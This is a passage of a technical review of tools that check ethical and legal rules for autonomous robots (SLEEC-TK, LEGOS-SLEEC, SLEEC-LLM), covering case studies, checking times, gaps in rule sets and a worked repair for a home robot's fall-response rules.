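Enforcement complements the check on designs. FDR can explore every trace of a model before deployment, including rare combinations such as a fall during an abandoned dressing session. An enforcer handles only the situations that arise, but it acts on the real robot, and operators can load new rules without rebuilding the control software. The enforcer depends on the robot's sensors, and De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rules are complete. Where no rule applies, the robot continues with its original plan.

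## What the case studies found and what the checks miss

In 2023, Getir Yaman and colleagues tried the first version of the rule checks on small rule sets for the dressing robot and the firefighting drone. In 2025, they published a larger study of the same two robots, for which five experts wrote most of the rules.

| Study | Robot | Rules | Conflicting pairs | Redundant pairs | Rules after repair |
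|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | dressing robot | 9 | 4 | 2 | not reported |
| 2023 | drone | 7 | 1 | 7 | not reported |
| 2025 | drone | 17 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| 2025 | dressing robot | 21 | 3 | 6 | 16 |

The counts for the two years are hard to compare because the checks changed in between. For example, the 2023 drone rules had only one conflict. One rule requires the drone to sound its alarm if the battery is critical and a person is nearby. The other requires it to fly home instead, unless the air is hotter than 35 degrees. Getir Yaman and colleagues read the second rule as a ban on the alarm. The pair seems to pass under the 2025 definitions, because the first rule doesn't mention going home and the drone can fly home before sounding the alarm.

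### What the experts changed

The five experts in the 2025 study, who covered law, ethics, psychology and engineering, first wrote rules on their own and then negotiated over them in further sessions. They supplied 27 of the 38 rules, and Getir Yaman and colleagues added the other 11, partly to exercise features of the language. Two of the added drone rules are identical except that one has a two-second deadline, so at least one of the redundancies was built into the added rules.

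In a session of about two hours, the researchers showed the experts every pair that the tool had reported, asked whether they understood the problem, and invited them to remove, change or combine rules, or leave them unchanged. The experts accepted every reported problem as real. If one session covered all 39 pairs, they had about three minutes for each, which is enough to recognise a duplicate but not to weigh privacy against safety. The experts and researchers also searched the rules by hand for problems that the tool had missed. The paper gives no result for this search, which could have shown how much the checks miss.

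Most of the redundancies in the drone's rules arose because the drone can do only a few things, which led the experts to write similar rules. Removing five rules resolved most of the duplication.

Each of the dressing robot's three conflicts arose because different experts had written the same rule but named the robot's capabilities differently. They resolved each conflict by deleting one version of the rule. The paper does not print these pairs, but as a made-up example, suppose one expert calls the user's answer `userAssents` and another calls it `userConsents`. After a fall, the first expert's rule requires a call for help if the user assents, and the second expert's rule forbids the call if the user does not consent. FDR treats the names as separate measures, so it also explores the case in which the user assents but does not consent, where the rules conflict.

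Teams need to find such mistakes, but an agreed list of names would have prevented them. Because of these mistakes, the study is also weak evidence about how often experts' norms really clash. It had two robots, five experts and no comparison group. It shows that people from several disciplines can use the checks and that they agree with the results, but it can't show how much the tool adds to careful reading.

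*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that bears more directly on that question. A lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for Casper, a robot that helps people with dementia, and checked them by hand. LEGOS-SLEEC, the Toronto tool, then found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote 19 rules for an app that monitors lung disease, and the tool found no conflicts or redundancies among them. Checking by hand may therefore work for 20 rules but not for 60. This is only a rough indication, because the two teams worked on different systems and all four people co-wrote the paper.

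### How long the checks take

In the 2023 study, Getir Yaman and colleagues ran 63 checks for the drone in under 70 seconds on a MacBook. They expected checking a full set of 100 to 200 rules to take at most tens of minutes. The drone's seven rules form 21 pairs, so each pair apparently needed three checks of about a second each. At that speed, checking 100 rules would take about four hours if every pair shared an event, so the forecast depended on most pairs not sharing one.

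The checks measured in 2025 took much longer, even though Getir Yaman and colleagues used a large server. They checked sets of 5, 10, 15 and 21 rules for the dressing robot. These sets contained 5, 12, 32 and 49 interacting pairs, respectively. They then repeated the checks with every deadline two, four and eight times as long.

| Deadlines | Longest time for both checks |
|---|---|
| as the experts wrote them | 2,300 seconds (38 minutes) |
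| doubled | 5,517 seconds (92 minutes) |
| four times as long | 19,123 seconds (5.3 hours) |
| eight times as long | unfinished after six hours for 49 pairs; 2,485 seconds for the smaller sets |

With the original deadlines, checking a pair takes up to 47 seconds, compared with about three seconds for the 2023 drone. At this speed, checking a set of 100 rules would take about 15 hours if the same share of pairs interacted. That is acceptable for work done once before deployment, and a team can check different pairs on different machines. But stakeholders could not revise a rule in a meeting and immediately see the result for the whole set.

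Conflict checks took time roughly proportional to the number of pairs, whereas the time for redundancy checks grew exponentially. FDR checks for a conflict by examining one combined process, for which it has very efficient algorithms, but it has to compare two processes to check for a redundancy.

Long deadlines take more computation to check because FDR counts time second by second. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that, in their implementation, measures can change value at every tock, so each extra second adds states for every combination of values. Two yes-or-no measures and a temperature from 0 to 35 have 144 combinations. This explanation does not fit their formal definition of a conflict, in which the environment process keeps each measure fixed. If the implementation lets values change, it may catch some conflicts that the definition leaves out, such as those that arise when a fire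 heats the air around the drone.

They propose letting one tock represent the largest unit of time that divides all the deadlines in a pair. For a one-minute deadline and a five-minute ban, a tock could last a minute, and the check would need 5 tocks instead of 300. With a two-second deadline and a five-minute ban, it would still need 150. They had not implemented this when they published. Another remedy is to exclude combinations of values that cannot occur, but somebody has to identify those combinations first.

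Getir Yaman and colleagues also expect the number of interacting pairs to grow more slowly than the square of the number of rules, as it did in their tests. But they chose the rules for the three smaller sets to include as many interacting pairs as possible, which raised the counts for those sets and made the growth look slower than it would have with randomly chosen rules.

### Making the results readable

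FDR reports a conflict as a list of events and tocks, which few lawyers can read. In 2023, eight users, including lawyers, philosophers and roboticists, wrote rules for their own projects with SLEECVAL. Getir Yaman and colleagues report that these users found the language intuitive but wanted clearer messages than FDR's output. The experts in the 2025 study also asked for an explanation of each conflict's cause. They liked seeing two rules at a time, because a large set of problems can be overwhelming.

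*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which uses a language model to explain the output. The tool gives the model the rules, their translation into CSP, the counterexample and a description of the robot. The model returns a scenario in plain English, the type of error and two suggested repairs.

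They tested it with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair a rule set with four planted conflicts. One group used the model for the home robot ALMI and the other for ASPEN, a forest-monitoring drone. The groups then swapped robots and worked without the model.

| Task | Conflicts fixed | Time | Submissions to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, with the model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
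| ASPEN, with the model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| ALMI, without the model | 2 of 4 | time ran out | 6 |
| ASPEN, without the model | 2 of 4 | time ran out | 8 |

Kleijwegt and colleagues report that the model cut both the time and the number of submissions by 63 percent, which roughly matches these figures if they are calculated per conflict fixed. The result is promising, especially as both groups used the model first and worked without it second, when they had more practice. But there were only two groups, and the model was compared with FDR's raw output, so a simple message written by a programmer might have helped as much.

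The experiment also measured only whether the conflicts disappeared, but deleting a rule that protects privacy removes a conflict as effectively as writing a careful exception. In a later test, independent experts should judge whether the repaired rules still express the original norms. Participants reported syntax errors in the model's suggestions, but these are less serious because the editor can catch them.

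The Toronto group received similar complaints about LEGOS-SLEEC. Its first version listed the value of every measure at every moment, and its case studies had about 25 measures on average. Kolyakov and colleagues changed it to show only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules. In a test with four people from different professions, all four resolved a conflict faster with the new version. However, the new version also had a better editor, and each person saw a different conflict with each version.

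### Problems that involve more than two rules

Checking pairs has a cost, because some problems appear only when three or more rules act together. Feng and colleagues give an example with these rules for a dressing robot:

```
r5 when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
   unless underDressed
r6 when OpenCurtainRequest then SignalOpenCurtain unless underDressed
r7 when SignalOpenCurtain then OpenCurtain within 20 minutes
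```

Together, r6 and r7 make r5 redundant. If a dressed user asks for the curtains to be open, r6 requires a signal, and r7 then requires the curtains to open within 20 minutes, which satisfies r5's 30-minute limit. Neither rule is enough alone, because r6 doesn't require the curtains to open and r7 applies only if there is a signal. SLEEC-TK compares r5 with one rule at a time, so it cannot find this redundancy.

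LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set of rules into first-order logic and uses a solver to look for a trace that meets given conditions. To test r5, it searches for a trace that obeys r6 and r7 but breaks r5. No such trace exists, so r5 is redundant. The tool uses the solver's proof to highlight the clauses responsible. If r7 allowed 40 minutes, the solver would find a trace in which the curtains open after 35 minutes, and r5 would no longer be redundant.

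This translation represents times as numbers, so the solver does not have to step through every second. On an ordinary laptop, LEGOS-SLEEC took less than a minute to check each of nine rule sets, the largest with 39 rules.

However, the two tools interpret the same rules differently. In LEGOS-SLEEC, a response without a deadline must happen at once, whereas in SLEEC-TK the robot may postpone it forever. The robot could therefore delay the signal in r6 indefinitely under SLEEC-TK, so r5 would not be redundant even if the toolkit compared all three rules. Feng and colleagues made no numerical comparison with SLEECVAL because the two tools define the problems differently. LEGOS-SLEEC's higher speed therefore does not show that it does the same job better, and there is no measurement of how often either tool misses what the other finds.

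### Rules that are missing or too strict

A set of rules can be free of conflicts and still allow serious harm or forbid the robot's main task. LEGOS-SLEEC tests for both problems, but stakeholders have to supply descriptions of the harms to prevent and the tasks to permit, as well as the rules.

For the first test, they describe a concern, which is behaviour that the rules should prevent. If the solver finds a trace that obeys every rule but still contains this behaviour, the rules are insufficient. For the second, they describe a purpose, which is behaviour that must remain possible. If no trace obeys every rule and achieves the purpose, the rules are over-restrictive. For example, one rule makes a robot call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another makes it leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot stay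 with the person for half an hour.

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, including a hospital triage robot, a self-driving car and a system that checks data-processing agreements. Eight people, among them a lawyer, an ethicist and three engineers, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand before the tool checked them. The abstract gives a total of 62 problems, but the detailed results add up to 68 that the stakeholders judged relevant:

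| Problem | Number |
|---|---|
| insufficient rules | 38 |
| situational conflicts | 20 |
| redundancies | 8 |
| over-restrictive rules | 2 |

More than half of the problems were gaps, which SLEEC-TK does not look for. Accordingly, 60 percent of the repairs added a rule and only 10 percent removed one, whereas the experts in the York study mostly removed rules. A team that checks only for conflicts and redundancies may end up with too few rules.

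The stakeholders dismissed another six concerns as spurious. They discussed others at length, including whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. The solver can show that the rules allow this, but people have to decide whether the rules should allow it.

All eight stakeholders were co-authors of the paper, but they did not help develop the tool. LEGOS-SLEEC looks for situations in which a rule triggers while other rules already block its response, so it can miss situational conflicts that arise less directly.

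### Words that the tools do not understand

Both tools treat the names of events and measures as arbitrary labels. If one rule requires muting all notifications when the battery is low and another requires sending the user a warning, neither tool detects a problem, because `MuteNotifications` and `SendUserWarning` are unrelated labels.

Feng and colleagues asked a language model to suggest such relations, for example that two events cannot happen together, for the same nine systems. The model suggested 103 relations, and most of the stakeholders accepted 53 of them. Adding these relations revealed 13 new problems. Six were vacuous conflicts, in which triggering a rule always leads to a violation. The earlier study had found no vacuous conflicts in these systems, partly because it ignored what the words meant.

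People still have to review the suggestions because nearly half are wrong. The review took between 4 and 30 minutes per system, which seems worthwhile to find a rule that the robot can never obey. SLEEC-TK would benefit from the same step, which could also have caught the duplicate names in the York study.

### Both methods applied to one robot

Calinescu and colleagues apply both methods to ALMI, the home robot that must call support after a fall if the person agrees. The pairwise check finds that this rule conflicts with the smoke-alarm rule, which can require a call during the four minutes after a refusal, when calls are banned.

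LEGOS-SLEEC finds a different problem. The robot treats silence as a refusal, so it may not call for help when a person is unconscious and cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues write that no trace exists in which the robot calls emergency services for an unresponsive person. This is true only of calls within four minutes. After that the ban ends and the robot may call, although nothing requires it to.

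They repair both problems by shortening the ban to one minute and adding a measure, `userResponsive`, so that the ban applies only to someone who can answer:

| After a fall | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| the person assents | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| the person responds but does not assent | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |
| the person does not respond | no call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |

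The bottom row is a clear improvement, although the robot must now be able to tell whether someone is responsive. The middle row is more doubtful because the repair passes the check partly by weakening the norm. The stakeholders wanted to respect a refusal, but the revised rule protects it for only a minute, even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would be better, but a defeater's measures are read at the moment of the fall, so it could not take account of an alarm that sounds later.

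The conflict check alone would not have revealed the danger to an unconscious person, because the original fall rule causes it on its own. LEGOS-SLEEC can find it only if somebody thinks to specify that the robot must be able to call for help when a person does not respond.

### When a rule set is complete

Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable situation. They call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules and exceptions, but do not propose any. The process that Feng and colleagues tested ends when the stakeholders have resolved every conflict and concern and consider the rules comprehensive. Participants said that checking for gaps made them more confident that they had written enough rules, but this confidence is justified only for the concerns they had listed.

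Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, start from goals instead. Stakeholders write down what the system should achieve and which values it should uphold, and a program then generates SLEEC rules from these goals. Since every rule can be traced to a goal, a team can see which of the stated goals still have no rules, but this does not reveal goals that nobody has mentioned.

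A second group of stakeholders could help by writing concerns for the first group's rules. If the solver kept finding gaps, the rules would not be ready. If several groups in a row found no new gaps, the team would have a reasonable, though not conclusive, case for stopping.
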